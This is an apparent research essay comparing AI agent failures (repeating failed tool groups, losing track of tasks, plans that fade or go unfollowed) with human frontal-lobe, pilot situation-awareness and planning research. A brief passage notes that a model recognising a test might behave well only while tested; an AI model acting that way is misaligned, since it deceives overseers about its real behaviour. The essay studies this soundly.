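Ye describes two profiles. In the concentration profile, the agent commits to one group and keeps calling it after it stops working. In the retention profile, the agent finds the working group but keeps calling the others as well. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 show retention, which wastes calls but usually completes the task.

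DeepSeek often showed concentration. In one run it settled on group A at the start and stayed with it through both changes. At turn 41 it tried two tools from group A and wrote "All failed" in its reasoning. It then got a time from a time-zone tool, drafted an email and finished with "Done." It did the same in all 25 turns after the change, and only the names and dates differed.

The controls show which low scores come from a failure to adapt. DeepSeek's accuracy was 0.82 when B kept working, 0.41 when A returned and 0.38 when C took over, so the change lowered its accuracy. GPT-5.5 scored 0.28 when nothing changed and 0.27 when A returned. Its accuracy fell to 0.14 when the unfamiliar group C took over, but much of its low score comes from calling several groups whether or not anything has changed.

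An agent can only perseverate on a group if it had already settled on it. Ye counts an agent as settled on a group if at least 80% of its calls went to that group over the last five turns before the change. DeepSeek had settled on B in 12 of 16 runs and Gemini in 10. When they missed group C in those runs, DeepSeek always went back to B, and Gemini did so 93% of the time. Patients with frontal lobe damage make the same error when sorting cards. MiMo had settled on B in only two runs, so its main problem was forming a routine.

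The profiles held up in a second harness, pi, though with only four runs per model. In pi, DeepSeek missed the working group on 72% of turns after the change to B and on 75% after the change to C.

### A prompt that helped two models out of four

Ye then added a short instruction to the prompt, telling the agent to keep using whichever tool had worked most recently, switch groups as soon as that tool failed, and avoid mixing groups within a turn.

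| Model | Accuracy without the instruction | Accuracy with it | Turns that missed a new working group |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.14 | 0.86 | 18%, then 0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.38 | 0.74 | 36%, then 0% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 34%, then 44% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.25 | 0.32 | 61%, then 52% |

GPT-5.5 had scored low mainly because it mixed groups, and the instruction told it not to, so its jump is less surprising than it looks. DeepSeek's improvement is more informative about perseveration. In nine of one set of 16 runs without the instruction, at most a fifth of the agent's calls after the last change went to the working group. This happened in no run with the instruction. In one of the improved runs, the agent tried B, then A, then C within a single turn, and used only C from then on.

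The two models that improved also score higher on a general index of AI capability. But there are only four models, each from a different company, so the pattern could easily reflect differences in training that have little to do with capability.

Clearer error messages didn't have the same effect. In a small follow-up, failed tools returned a notice that they were temporarily unavailable. GPT-5.5's accuracy went from 0.06 to 0.05 on one of the hardest paths, and DeepSeek's barely changed either. However, GPT-5.5 called all three groups on fewer turns.

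The way a developer describes the tools also affects how many an agent calls. In two other settings, Ye presented the same tool groups either as complementary parts of one service or as rival providers. When the groups were described as rivals, agents called fewer of them per turn in 53 of 64 matched pairs. With five groups of cloud-storage tools, GPT-5.5 went from calling all five on each turn to calling about one. Calling fewer groups didn't always help, because Gemini settled on one that didn't work.

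### Similar behaviour, different causes

DeepSeek's "All failed" turn resembles the behaviour of patients who could name the sorting categories and still sorted wrongly. In both cases the relevant information was available but didn't change what happened next. The likeness is only in behaviour, though, and even among people the same behaviour can have different causes. Stuss and colleagues suspect that loss of set comes from disrupted automatic processing after damage to the lower middle part of the frontal lobes, and from weak sustained attention after damage to the right outer part. Owen (1993) contrasted the mechanisms behind poor set-shifting in frontal patients and in people with Parkinson's disease.

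An agent may repeat itself because of frequency bias, a tendency to choose the action that appears most often in its context, regardless of the reward it brought. This would explain why an agent stays with group A after dozens of failed calls, without requiring anything like the frontal lobe damage seen in patients.

Hao and colleagues found that their models could reproduce the error patterns of impaired patients when asked to play that role. They take this as a sign that the models may have a cognitive architecture similar to the brain's, at least for set-shifting. That inference seems weak, because a model trained on descriptions of such patients could imitate them even if it worked nothing like their brains.

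*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) tests Centaur, a language model trained on human choices from 160 experiments. It shows that a model can predict people's choices well and still behave very differently from them. Suppose a person chooses repeatedly between two slot machines, and the better machine becomes the worse one halfway through. The rule "same choice as last time" predicts most of the person's choices correctly, but a program that applies the rule to its own choices may never switch machines.

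Centaur had a similar weakness. It predicted people's next choices well on tasks like those in its training, but when it made the choices itself, in some runs it never switched after the payoffs reversed. On card sorting, which it was not trained on, it made far more errors of both kinds than people do.

Models and people also tend to have difficulty with different things. Haznitrama and colleagues compared scores across the conditions of their tests and found that only GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had patterns of difficulty that matched the human one about as closely as people match each other. For the other eight models, the correlation with people was near zero or negative.

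### Predictions that could fail

The comparison is more useful as a source of hypotheses. In patients, perseveration and loss of set can occur separately. If the same is true of agents, some changes to the model or the harness should reduce useless repetition without reducing drift, or the reverse. If every change that reduces one also reduces the other by a similar amount, agents may have a single fault where patients have at least two.

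Warnings should also help agents, since announcing each change more than doubled the number of rules that the worst-affected patients completed. Ye's notices of unavailable tools didn't produce a similar gain. This counts somewhat against the comparison, but there were few runs and the notices reported only that a tool was down. A closer test would tell the agent at the moment of the change that a different group now works, without naming the group.

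Ye's figures only partly support the prediction that a firmer habit is harder to break. Gemini runs that had settled on B missed group C on 71% of turns, compared with 57% for all Gemini runs. For DeepSeek, the figures were 36% and 34%. The DeepSeek comparison is harder to interpret because runs such as the one already stuck on group A count as not having settled on B.

The interruption experiments could easily be adapted for agents. A researcher could insert a short, irrelevant exchange midway through a fixed procedure and leave the agent's history complete. If agents lose their place as the students did, errors should rise on the next step and then fall back, and repeats should outnumber skips. If the agent carries on unaffected and makes such errors only after the harness has removed part of its history, missing information would be a better explanation than the interruption itself.

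## Does the agent know where it stands in its task?

Card sorting and interruption tests record what a person or an agent does next, so researchers have to infer what that person or agent knew. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, test this more directly by stopping the work without warning and asking the operator what is going on.

These questions test situation awareness. The most cited definition comes from a 1995 paper by Mica Endsley, who divides it into three levels: perceiving what matters in the surroundings, understanding what it means, and foreseeing what will happen next. *A Review of Situation Awareness Literature Relevant to Pilot Surveillance Functions* (Uhlarik and Comerford, 2002) illustrates them with an aircraft approaching high ground. A pilot who sees the terrain is at Level 1, and one who recognises it as a hazard is at Level 2. At Level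 3, the pilot can estimate when the aircraft would hit the ground and when it has to turn.

Endsley's concept covers only knowledge of things that change. It includes an air traffic controller's knowledge of where the aircraft are now, but not of how many airports are in the sector. It also covers only what a person knows, not how they found it out. Adams, Tenney and Pew (1995) disagreed with that second limit, arguing that what people know directs where they look, and what they see there changes what they know. For example, a pilot on a familiar route sees a river, remembers that mountains lie ahead and looks north for them.

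An agent's beliefs guide its tool calls, and those calls supply most of its input, so a wrong belief can keep the agent from the evidence that would correct it. For example, GPT-3.5-turbo kept returning to the same kitchen cabinet and finding the same cloth, while the soap it needed was on the countertop.

### Another meaning of the same phrase

In AI safety, "situational awareness" usually means that a model knows it is a model and can tell when it is being trained or tested. Researchers worry about this because a model that recognises a test could behave well only during the test. An agent can have this kind of awareness without the aviation kind. For example, it might correctly guess that it is in a benchmark but not realise that it has already read a file.

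Some work on AI uses "situational awareness" in a sense closer to Endsley's. *AI Awareness* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) defines it as keeping an accurate picture of the external environment and anticipating its future states. The paper treats a system's knowledge of its own identity and limits separately, as self-awareness. From here on, "situational awareness" has its aviation meaning.

### Where pilots go wrong

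In *Sources of Situation Awareness Errors in Aviation* (1996), Jones and Endsley used the three levels to classify errors described in aviation incident reports. They placed 76.3% at Level 1, 20.3% at Level 2 and 3.4% at Level 3. Level 1 includes cases where information was unavailable or hard to detect, and cases where the pilot failed to check it, misread it or forgot it.

The low figure for Level 3 doesn't show that pilots are good at foreseeing trouble. A pilot who never saw the terrain had no chance to misjudge the time to impact, so errors at Level 1 hide weaknesses at the higher levels. A missed warning is probably also easier to spot in a written report than a poor forecast.

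### The three levels in an agent's run

A typical Level 1 error for an agent is missing an error message. Researchers can check exactly what text the model received, an advantage they lack with pilots. Suppose a test prints 300 lines and the error is on line 280. If the harness passes on only the first 200 lines, the model never receives the error message. If the harness passes on all 300 and the agent carries on as though the test had succeeded, the message was available but had no effect. Both count as Level 1 errors in Jones and Endsley's scheme, but they need different fixes.

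At Level 2, an agent may misjudge what is finished. For example, it may know that it edited a file and conclude that it has met the requirement, even though a later test failed. The agent counting clusters of servers made a different kind of Level 2 error. It apparently didn't work out why its search kept returning the same server.

At Level 3, an agent fails to foresee that it will run out of steps or context. The shopping agent in the HORIZON benchmark already had its answer but kept browsing until it reached the step limit. Whether this was a failure of foresight depends partly on whether the agent knew about the limit. If the harness doesn't include its step count in the prompt, the model can only estimate the count from the history.

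*Broken components versus broken systems*, a commentary on the human-factors debate, argues that systems, not individual people, lose situation awareness. That view fits well when an agent overruns a limit that is stored in its harness but missing from the model's prompt. Adding the number of remaining steps to the prompt would be easier than training a model to guess it.

Wang and colleagues sorted HORIZON's failures into seven categories without using Endsley's levels. The placement below is an interpretation of their examples, and some rows could reasonably go elsewhere.

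| HORIZON category | Level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | 1 | The agent doesn't notice that a slow page has left it on the wrong profile |
| Memory limitation | 1 | The figures it needs are no longer in its input |
| Catastrophic forgetting | 1 | An earlier choice no longer affects what it does, and Jones and Endsley class forgetting as Level 1 |
| History error accumulation | 2 | The agent sees that a click had no effect but doesn't work out why |
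| False assumption | 2 | The agent treats an invented name as a known fact |
| Instruction | 2, or outside the scheme | The agent misreads the request, but the request never changes, so Endsley's definition may exclude it |
| Planning error | 3, or outside the scheme | The agent doesn't foresee the harm in deleting a backup, or it has the facts and still chooses badly |

The last row decides whether agents look like pilots. For Claude 4 Sonnet, environment errors and memory limitation add up to 34.7% of failures. Catastrophic forgetting adds at most 4.4 points, so Level 1 accounts for between 35% and 39%, about half the pilots' share. But Jones and Endsley counted only errors of awareness. If planning errors, at 46.5%, are failures of choice and don't belong in the total, the Level 1 share becomes

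$$\frac{34.7}{100 - 46.5} \approx 65\% \quad\text{to}\quad \frac{39.1}{100 - 46.5} \approx 73\%$$

which is close to the pilots' 76%. Transcript labels can't settle which calculation is right, because an agent that deletes a backup too early leaves the same transcript whether it thought the transfer was complete or never considered the matter. Someone would have to ask it just before the deletion.

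### Stopping the work to ask

Uhlarik and Comerford divide measures of situation awareness into three types. For explicit measures, researchers ask people what they know. For implicit measures, researchers infer awareness from performance, such as how far an aircraft has strayed from its assigned heading. For subjective measures, operators or observers rate awareness.

A common subjective measure is the Situation Awareness Rating Technique, or SART, in which operators rate ten aspects of the task from 1 to 7. Wattearachchi, Lakshika and colleagues (2025), in *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction*, give its scoring rule as

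$$S_{\text{SART}} = U - (D - S)$$

where $U$ is the operator's understanding of the situation, $D$ is the demand on attention and $S$ is the attention available. This would be a poor way to test an agent for premature stopping. An agent that wrongly believes it has finished would presumably rate its understanding highly.

The best-known explicit measure is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT, which Endsley developed for simulated air combat. The computer freezes the simulation at a random moment and blanks the displays. The pilot then answers questions from a prepared bank, such as what the aircraft's current altitude is, and the computer marks each answer right or wrong against the simulator's data. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of fourteen earlier reviews, identified 38 measurement tools and found the most extensive evidence of validity for SAGAT,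 but also concerns about its ease of use.

Endsley's *Measurement of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* reported two studies in which freezing the flight to question pilots did not change how they flew. According to Uhlarik and Comerford, neither the number of freezes nor their length affected pilots' performance, and pilots answered as accurately late in a freeze as early in one. This steady accuracy partly answers another critic, Fracker, who had warned that unrehearsed material stays accurate in working memory for only about two seconds.

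Agent benchmarks mostly use implicit measures. AgentBench and HORIZON score whether the agent completed the task, then look for causes of failure in how the runs ended or in the transcripts, which is closer to an observer's rating. Ye's test with failing tools counts the agent's calls to each tool. None of the three stops a run to question the agent, and doing so seems to be uncommon in agent research generally.

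Most runs end with a closing message in which the agent states, unprompted, what it believes. When an agent writes "Done", a researcher can check whether the task is done. Jha and colleagues found such mistaken approvals far more often in failed runs than in successful ones. But the closing message comes too late to show when the agent's understanding of the task went wrong. Endsley had the same reservation about questioning pilots after a flight, which may reliably capture only their awareness at the end of it.

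### A freeze at step 40

Here is an invented example of how a freeze probe might work on an agent. The agent has to convert twelve configuration files to a new format, test each one and write a short report. The prompt includes a limit of 60 steps. By step 40, the agent has converted eight files. The test for file 5 failed at step 22, and the agent moved on without fixing the file. The harness compacted the history at step 31.

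At step 40, the researcher copies the text the model would receive next, adds a question to the copy and switches off the tools. Each question goes into a separate copy so one question can't reveal the answer to another.

| Level | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What was the result of the latest test on file 5? | It failed |
| 2 | Which files still need work? | Files 5, 9, 10, 11 and 12 |
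| 3 | At the present pace, will the whole job fit within the limit? | No |

Answering the Level 3 question takes a little arithmetic. Eight files in 40 steps is five steps per file, so the four unconverted files will use all 20 remaining steps, leaving none for repairing file 5 or writing the report.

Suppose the agent answers that only files 9 to 12 need work. The researcher can check the summary that replaced the early history. If the summary lists file 5 as converted and omits the failed test, the likely fault is in the agent's memory design. If it includes the failure, the model had the information but drew the wrong conclusion. The researcher can also restore the full history from before compaction in another copy. If the agent then answers correctly, the summary probably caused the error. If the answer is still wrong, the lost text can't be the whole explanation.

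After the copies answer, the researcher discards them, and the original run continues to step 41 with no trace of the questions. This works because the model keeps nothing between calls. Unlike the model, a pilot who is asked about altitude still has the questions in mind when flying on. Ye used the same property to branch saved sessions.

If the copy can use tools, the researcher also has to copy the files, or a command run by the copy could alter the original's work. A folder of code is easy to copy, but a live website or an email account is often impossible to copy. Switching off the tools avoids the problem, but then the copy can't answer questions that the agent would normally answer by looking something up.

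Copies also help with a statistical weakness of the method. Each answer is simply right or wrong, so Uhlarik and Comerford note that SAGAT needs more data than some other measures. If the true rate of correct answers is $p$ and there are $n$ independent answers, the standard error of the measured rate is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With $p = 0.8$, twenty answers give a standard error of about 9 percentage points, and 400 answers reduce it to 2 points. Collecting 400 answers from pilots in a simulator is expensive, while an agent can supply them in an afternoon. The answers should come from many runs, because questioning 400 copies of the agent at the same moment measures its awareness at that moment precisely but reveals little about its awareness in general.

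### An open-book exam

Asking a copy of the agent keeps the question from affecting the original run, but the question can still affect the copy's answer. Sarter and Woods (1995) objected that a freeze question may act as a cue, so the answers show what people can recall when asked, which may differ from what they would have thought important on their own. A copy asked about file 5 may go back through its history and find the failed test, while the original goes straight on to file 9.

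This objection is stronger for agents than for pilots. SAGAT blanks the displays so that pilots have to answer from memory. An agent's history is both its display and its memory, so a researcher can't remove one without the other. The probe therefore measures what the agent can work out from its input when asked, but doesn't show that the agent had already worked it out.

Two precautions would reduce the problem. The researcher could ask an open question first, such as what remains to be done, and ask about particular files only in separate copies. The copy should also get about as much room to reason as the agent uses in an ordinary step. Whether a model reasoned before answering made a large difference to the card-sorting scores that Hao and colleagues recorded, so a probe that allowed long reasoning could show an awareness that the agent never has while working.

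The other meaning of situational awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, also causes a difficulty here. A model that recognises a sudden quiz as a test may answer more carefully than it works on its task. Quizzing a copy of the run can't prevent that, but it does stop that recognition from carrying over into the original run.

### Is "situation awareness" an explanation?

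Human-factors researchers have argued for thirty years about whether situation awareness explains anything, and they don't agree on how to define it. The nine articles in a 1995 special issue of the journal *Human Factors* on the subject used nine different definitions.

In that issue, *Situation Awareness* (Flach, 1995) warned that the reasoning easily becomes circular, so that situation awareness ends up "as the cause of itself". An investigator infers from a pilot's wrong response that the pilot lost awareness, then explains the response by the loss of awareness. This mistake is just as easy to make with agents. Someone sees an agent repeat a search, infers that it has lost track of its task, and then gives this as the reason for the repeated search.

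Flach wanted to keep the term as a useful description that groups similar events, so that researchers can look for something the events have in common. Uhlarik and Comerford give the example of errors that turn out to involve displays with several modes. A researcher can then change the number of modes and observe what operators do. For agents, the common feature might be a recent compaction, which a researcher can also add or remove.

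In *Human factors and folk models*, Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) made a broader criticism of concepts borrowed from everyday psychology. They argued that such concepts replace one label with another instead of breaking a large idea into measurable parts, that no evidence could refute them, and that people apply them to situations they were never meant to cover. Their main example was complacency, the supposed tendency of operators to trust automation too much. They proposed focusing less on inferred states of mind and more on characteristics of performance.

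Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008 that a large body of experiments supports the concepts of situation awareness, mental workload and trust in automation. They argued that researchers can measure these concepts through behaviour, physiology and people's own ratings, that evidence can refute claims about them, and that the concepts are distinct from performance. Endsley's reply, *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings*, attributed the criticisms of the three-level model to misreadings of it.

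For agents, researchers can answer the charge of circularity with a freeze probe, scoring the agent's awareness by comparing its statement with logs and files before they see what it does next. The charge of overstretching is harder to dismiss, because Endsley's model explains awareness through the limits of human attention and working memory, and a language model that receives its whole history at every call has different limits. The three levels may still be useful for sorting an agent's errors, but the theory of why people make those errors can't be assumed to apply to agents.

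### Knowing and then doing something else

Even a perfect score on the questions might not predict behavior. Pritchett, Hansman and Johnson (1995) raised this objection to freeze probes, which show what pilots know but leave researchers to guess how the pilots would act on it.

In people, situation awareness is only loosely related to performance. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found a moderate positive association between the two. Wattearachchi and colleagues had 31 people guide a simulated swarm of 20 robots towards a target. Participants' scores on freeze probes, which are questions asked while the simulation is paused, correlated with their performance, and the questions about perception and projection mattered most. Wattearachchi and colleagues also describe an earlier study in which a new fighter aircraft improved pilots' awareness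 but mission results stayed disappointing, partly because the pilots hadn't fully adapted their tactics to what they now knew.

With agents, a researcher can measure the connection directly. The copies answer a question at step 40, the original run continues, and the researcher compares

$$\Delta = P(\text{error at next step} \mid \text{wrong answer}) - P(\text{error at next step} \mid \text{right answer})$$

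over many runs. If $\Delta$ is near zero, the probe measures something that has little to do with the agent's next move. A large $\Delta$ would be encouraging but could still mislead, because a confusing moment in a task might produce both wrong answers and wrong actions.

A better test would supply the missing knowledge. With the tools on and the files copied too, the researcher inserts a true statement into one set of copies that the test for file 5 failed. The other set gets a true but irrelevant statement, such as that the test for file 3 passed. If the copies told about file 5 repair it more often, not knowing about the failure was at least part of the cause. If both sets go on to file 9 equally often, the problem is how the agent uses the information. The researcher controls the inserted statement and can observe the repair, so the experiment doesn't depend on treating awareness as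 a hidden cause.

Ye's results are close to the second outcome. DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote "All failed", which would pass as a correct Level 1 answer, yet it still ended the turn as though the job were done. Telling it to switch groups as soon as a tool failed nearly doubled its accuracy, although the instruction gave no information about which tools were working. That agent, at least, seems to have lacked a rule for acting on a failure it had already noticed.

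## Is the plan at fault, or the carrying out of it?

DeepSeek-V4-Pro detected the failure but didn't act on it. Either it never produced a plan for what to do when a tool fails, or it produced one and didn't follow it.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes planning, which is deciding what steps to take and in what order, from execution, which is carrying them out. An agent booking a flight might plan to check the times, baggage allowance and reviews of every flight, apply any discounts, and choose one based on cost and travel time. Leaving baggage allowance out of the plan would be a planning error, while losing track of which flights it had checked would be an execution error.

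Planning errors were the largest category in the HORIZON runs that Wang and colleagues labelled. But the same transcript can often be read as showing either a faulty plan or faulty execution, so a better test is to give a model a correct plan and see whether it still fails.

### How small errors add up

An agent can fail a long task without losing its place at all. Suppose it gets each step right with probability $p$. Its chance of getting $t$ steps right in a row is $p^t$. To find the task length $H$ at which it succeeds with probability $s$, set $p^H = s$ and take logarithms:

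$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

An agent with 99% accuracy per step has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 69 steps. At 99.9% accuracy, it has the same chance on a task of about 693 steps, so a gain of less than one percentage point makes the feasible task ten times longer. For an 80% chance of success, the lengths shrink to about 22 and 223 steps.

The formula assumes that accuracy stays the same at every step, whatever happened earlier, and that the agent never corrects a mistake, so a single error ruins the task. The second assumption is often too pessimistic, because agents can rerun a test or fix a file. Sinha and colleagues found that the first can also be wrong, because accuracy can fall at later steps.

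### A sum that needs no planning

In one experiment, researchers gave models a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number, added it to a running total and wrote the new total. The words serve as the plan and the dictionary supplies the facts, so the task tests only how well the model carries out the plan.

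The first tests used open Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which had to answer without reasoning first. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake.

Compounding errors explain only part of the drop in accuracy. Sinha and colleagues scored each turn by whether the model correctly added the new number to its own previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an early mistake didn't count against later turns. Accuracy on this measure still fell as the run went on.

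Accuracy could decline over many turns because the input gets longer, or because the model's own earlier mistakes make new ones more likely. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. If the history contains no errors, any decline since the first turn must come from length. Any further decline when they add errors without changing the length must come from the errors.

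Both effects appeared. With a clean history, the smaller models did worse at turn 100 than at turn 1, while models with more than 200 billion parameters stayed almost perfect. But all of these models, including the largest, did worse as the share of planted errors rose. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They suggest it happens because models learn to continue a text plausibly, and a plausible continuation of a text full of mistakes contains more mistakes.

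Reasoning removed the effect of earlier errors, but only in models trained to reason. Qwen3 models with reasoning mode switched on were as accurate at turn 100 after a history of only wrong answers as after one with no errors. Asking ordinary models to work step by step didn't remove the effect. Asking models to check their previous total first didn't remove it either, and it used up the context window faster and introduced new arithmetic errors.

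The reasoning models didn't refer to their earlier answers in their working, so they were presumably adding up the numbers from scratch. That protects a running sum from earlier mistakes, but an agent can't always start over, because it may already have done something it can't undo, such as sending an email.

Sinha and colleagues also measured how many words a model could add up in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. These are 2025 results, and newer models have since replaced all four:

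| Model | Words added in one turn |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

Without any reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 couldn't manage more than six.

It is unclear how much of this applies to real agents. Sinha and colleagues reviewed failed runs that other researchers had annotated and estimated that about 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks) resembled self-conditioning. But they were looking for agents that repeated earlier mistakes, which an agent can also do because its plan is bad, and one of the labels they counted was "inefficient plan".

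In *The Cost of Failure* (2026), GPT-5 solved 90.9% of mathematics problems when its code ran without errors and 61.5% when at least one error occurred. Harder problems probably account for part of that gap.

### Old errors and new ones

Self-conditioning means making new mistakes after seeing old ones. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) shows that carrying an old mistake forward is a separate fault, using a 400-step ledger task. Qwen3-8B, with reasoning off, received one record at a time and had to number it, add two integers and report whether the record's code had appeared before.

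The count was perfect over 8,000 steps on each of two machines. Serval then raised one number in the model's history by ten, at about step 100, and the count stayed ten too high in all 20 runs. The model was still adding one correctly each time, so the scoring in the running-sum study would have marked every later step as right. When Serval put the true count in front of each new message, all 20 runs returned to it within two steps.

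Recognising old codes is closer to what an agent must do to avoid repeating itself. Here the risk of a first error rose from 0.19% per step in the first half of the ledger to about 1.1% in the second. Part of the rise came from long gaps, which could only occur late. The model missed 20 of 80 codes last seen 150 steps earlier, but at gaps of 5 and 40 steps it did no worse late in the run than early on. The rest of the rise came from false alarms, in which the model reported a new code as old. This happened once in the first half and 39 times in the second. In an agent, a miss would mean redoing finished work, and a false alarm would mean skipping work that still needed doing.

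Both experiments take place entirely in text, so a researcher can fix a wrong total by editing the history. An agent's mistake may also be stored in a database, which editing the history doesn't change.

*Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues, 2026) studied 319 runs in which an agent filling in a grid, such as a weekly meal plan, had saved a wrong value. The researchers restored each run at the same point, changed only the history, and let GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 continue. The score is the share of the next two or three unfinished squares that ended up correct.

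| History given to the new model | Squares correct |
|---|---|
| Original, with the error visible | 50% |
| Original plus a note with no useful content | 51% |
| Original plus a note naming the error and the right value | 66% |
| Rewritten so that the agent appears to have saved the right value | 44% |

The last two histories both contain the right value, so seeing it isn't enough. A plausible explanation is that the model moves on because the rewritten history marks the square as done. A visible error may encourage more errors, but it also shows the agent that something still needs fixing. The two histories differ in other ways too. For example, the note comes from the user, while the rewritten step appears to be the agent's own.

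### The case for blaming the plan

The running-sum study shows that execution can fail when the plan is perfect. It can't show how often real agents fail for that reason, because real agents have to make their own plans.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, argue that agents choose badly at the start and never recover. In their account, an agent that reasons one step at a time is following a greedy rule. In state $s$ it takes the action with the best immediate score:

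$$\pi_{\text{greedy}}(s) = \arg\max_{a} \hat{u}(s,a)$$

They prove that such a rule can do arbitrarily badly. For any two actions where the score prefers $a$ to $b$, they construct a world in which $a$ leads to no reward and $b$ leads to a reward of $M$. The greedy agent gets nothing, however large $M$ is. Beam search, which keeps several candidate paths open, doesn't solve the problem if the same scores decide which paths to drop. In some of these worlds, looking one step further ahead is enough to find the reward.

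The test used questions that an agent answers by moving from fact to fact through a network, such as from a film to its director to a prize. The agent could see the available moves, and the network always contained a route to the answer. Some first moves were traps that looked best at first but led away from the answer.

| Method | Fell into a constructed trap on the first move | Recovered after its first error |
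|---|---|---|
| One step at a time | 55.6% | 5.4% |
| Beam search | 71.9% | 11.4% |
| Short lookahead | 23.6% | 22.4% |
| FLARE | 17.8% | 29.7% |

The proposed method, FLARE, simulates several possible futures, three steps deep by default. It scores each one as a whole and uses the scores to choose the next action. It takes only that action before planning again.

The best evidence that early choices cause the failures is that all the methods compared did about equally well when the researchers forced a correct first move, and all failed when they forced a trap. Better foresight also helped on household tasks, where FLARE raised success from 61.3% to 77.8%. But a model trained by trial and error to reason before acting reached 77.4% without FLARE, so explicit simulation may not be the only way to get this benefit.

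The proof covers a rule that scores only the next step. A model that reasons at length before each action may well consider later consequences, so the proof doesn't show that such models can't plan. The network experiments also used older models, mainly Llama 3.1 8B, in settings where nothing was hidden or random.

Newer models still seem to have weak foresight. In *The Tasteful Agent* (2026), models chose between ways to continue a long task, and they were less accurate when the consequences of the choice were further off. Raising GPT-5.6 Sol from its lowest to its highest reasoning setting lowered its accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. *The Tasteful Agent* suggests that the evidence needed to make the right choice appears only later in the work. If so, some of these errors aren't failures to think ahead, and an agent would do better to try one option and be ready to switch.

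After FLARE improved the planning, wrong early commitments were no longer the main cause of failure. The remaining failures came mostly from searching too little or ending badly, which included looping and stopping before reaching an answer. *Does The Way You Plan Matter?* (2026) reports that web agents that revised their plans as they went also often entered loops, lost track of progress or marked parts of the task as complete too early. Planning more often evidently doesn't prevent these errors, and replanning depends on knowing what is already done.

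### Good plans that agents don't follow

Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, had models write a plan and then work through the task with that plan in the prompt, but nothing forced them to follow it. A program checked whether the agent had carried out the steps in order, allowing extra actions in between. On household, web and coding tasks, between 12% and 45% of runs passed this check, depending on the model and benchmark. On a second set of web tasks, 42% to 68% passed. On household tasks, agents followed plans of four or five steps in 37% to 50% of runs, and plans of six or seven steps in 5% to 21%.

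These percentages are rough. On a sample of 100 runs, the program agreed with two human annotators at a kappa of only 0.31 and 0.34, and the annotators agreed with each other at 0.35.

The success rates are firmer evidence. Adding a plan to the prompt raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's success rate on household tasks only from 44% to 48%. The rate rose to 63% when the harness instead gave the agent one planned step at a time and had it revise the rest of the plan after each result, although a language model gave the plans in both versions the same score, 2.84 out of 3. Splitting the task into subgoals and assigning each to a separate worker brought the rate to 84%.

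The highest figure, 92%, came from an agent that tried several plans and kept the best attempt, so part of that gain comes from extra tries. The one-step-at-a-time version had no extra tries, so its gain suggests that carrying out the plan was a real weakness. Some of that gain may still come from better planning, because the agent kept revising.

Ratings of plan quality hardly predicted success, with correlations no higher than 0.18. This is weaker evidence against the importance of good plans than it seems, because most of the plans scored close to the maximum, and a correlation is hard to find when scores vary so little.

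Experiments that change the plan show that its content matters. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (*From Plan to Action*, 2026) examined 21,120 runs of a coding agent with four models. The standard plan was to find the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a new test, fix it and validate the fix. Success fell when they removed the plan, and they concluded that an incomplete plan was worse than no plan. Some of the harm had little to do with planning, though. When they dropped the reproduction step, DeepSeek-R1 began writing malformed tool calls in 349 tasks, and many of those runs ended early.

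A sound plan could also cause repetition. In some tasks, the agent followed the plan's instruction to reproduce the bug but wrote a faulty test, then kept changing the code and failing the same test. Without the plan, the same model skipped the test and fixed the bug. The agent with the plan was doing what the plan required, though someone reading only the end of its transcript would see an agent stuck in a loop.

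### How long does a plan keep its influence?

Liu and colleagues also repeated the plan every five steps, and success rose for all four models. Only DeepSeek-V3 followed the plan more closely with the reminders. The plan may lose influence as the history grows, which would explain DeepSeek-V3's gain, but the other three models must have benefited in some other way.

*Plans Fade Fast* (Mehta and Datta, 2026) measures a plan's influence inside the model. The method, replay pairing, starts with an ordinary run of a household task. Before the agent's second action, the researchers send a message asking for a step-by-step plan, which stays in the history. They later replay the run with the same actions and observations but without the request or the plan.

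Just before each action, they record the model's hidden state, a long list of numbers that represents its processing of the input so far. They then compare the state with the plan, $h_A$, to the state without it, $h_B$:

$$\text{contrast} = 1 - \cos(h_A, h_B)$$

A value of zero means the two states point in the same direction, so including the plan makes no difference on this measure. Before the plan appears, the two histories are identical and the contrast is practically zero.

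With Llama-3.1-70B on 80 tasks, the average contrast was 0.453 before the first action after the plan and 0.110 before the second, a fourfold drop. The 8-billion-parameter version showed a similar drop, from 0.382 to 0.068. In Qwen3-32B with reasoning on, the contrast grew to about 0.13 by the latest steps measured. That test covered only 15 tasks with longer runs, but it shows that the contrast doesn't always fade quickly.

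Even in Llama, the drop doesn't prove that the model forgot its plan. Mehta and Datta point out that the two histories differ in length and structure as well as content. Both also include the thoughts that the agent wrote while following the plan. If the agent wrote that it would now heat the egg as planned, that part of the plan appears in both histories from then on. The contrast would then shrink even if the plan still guided every action.

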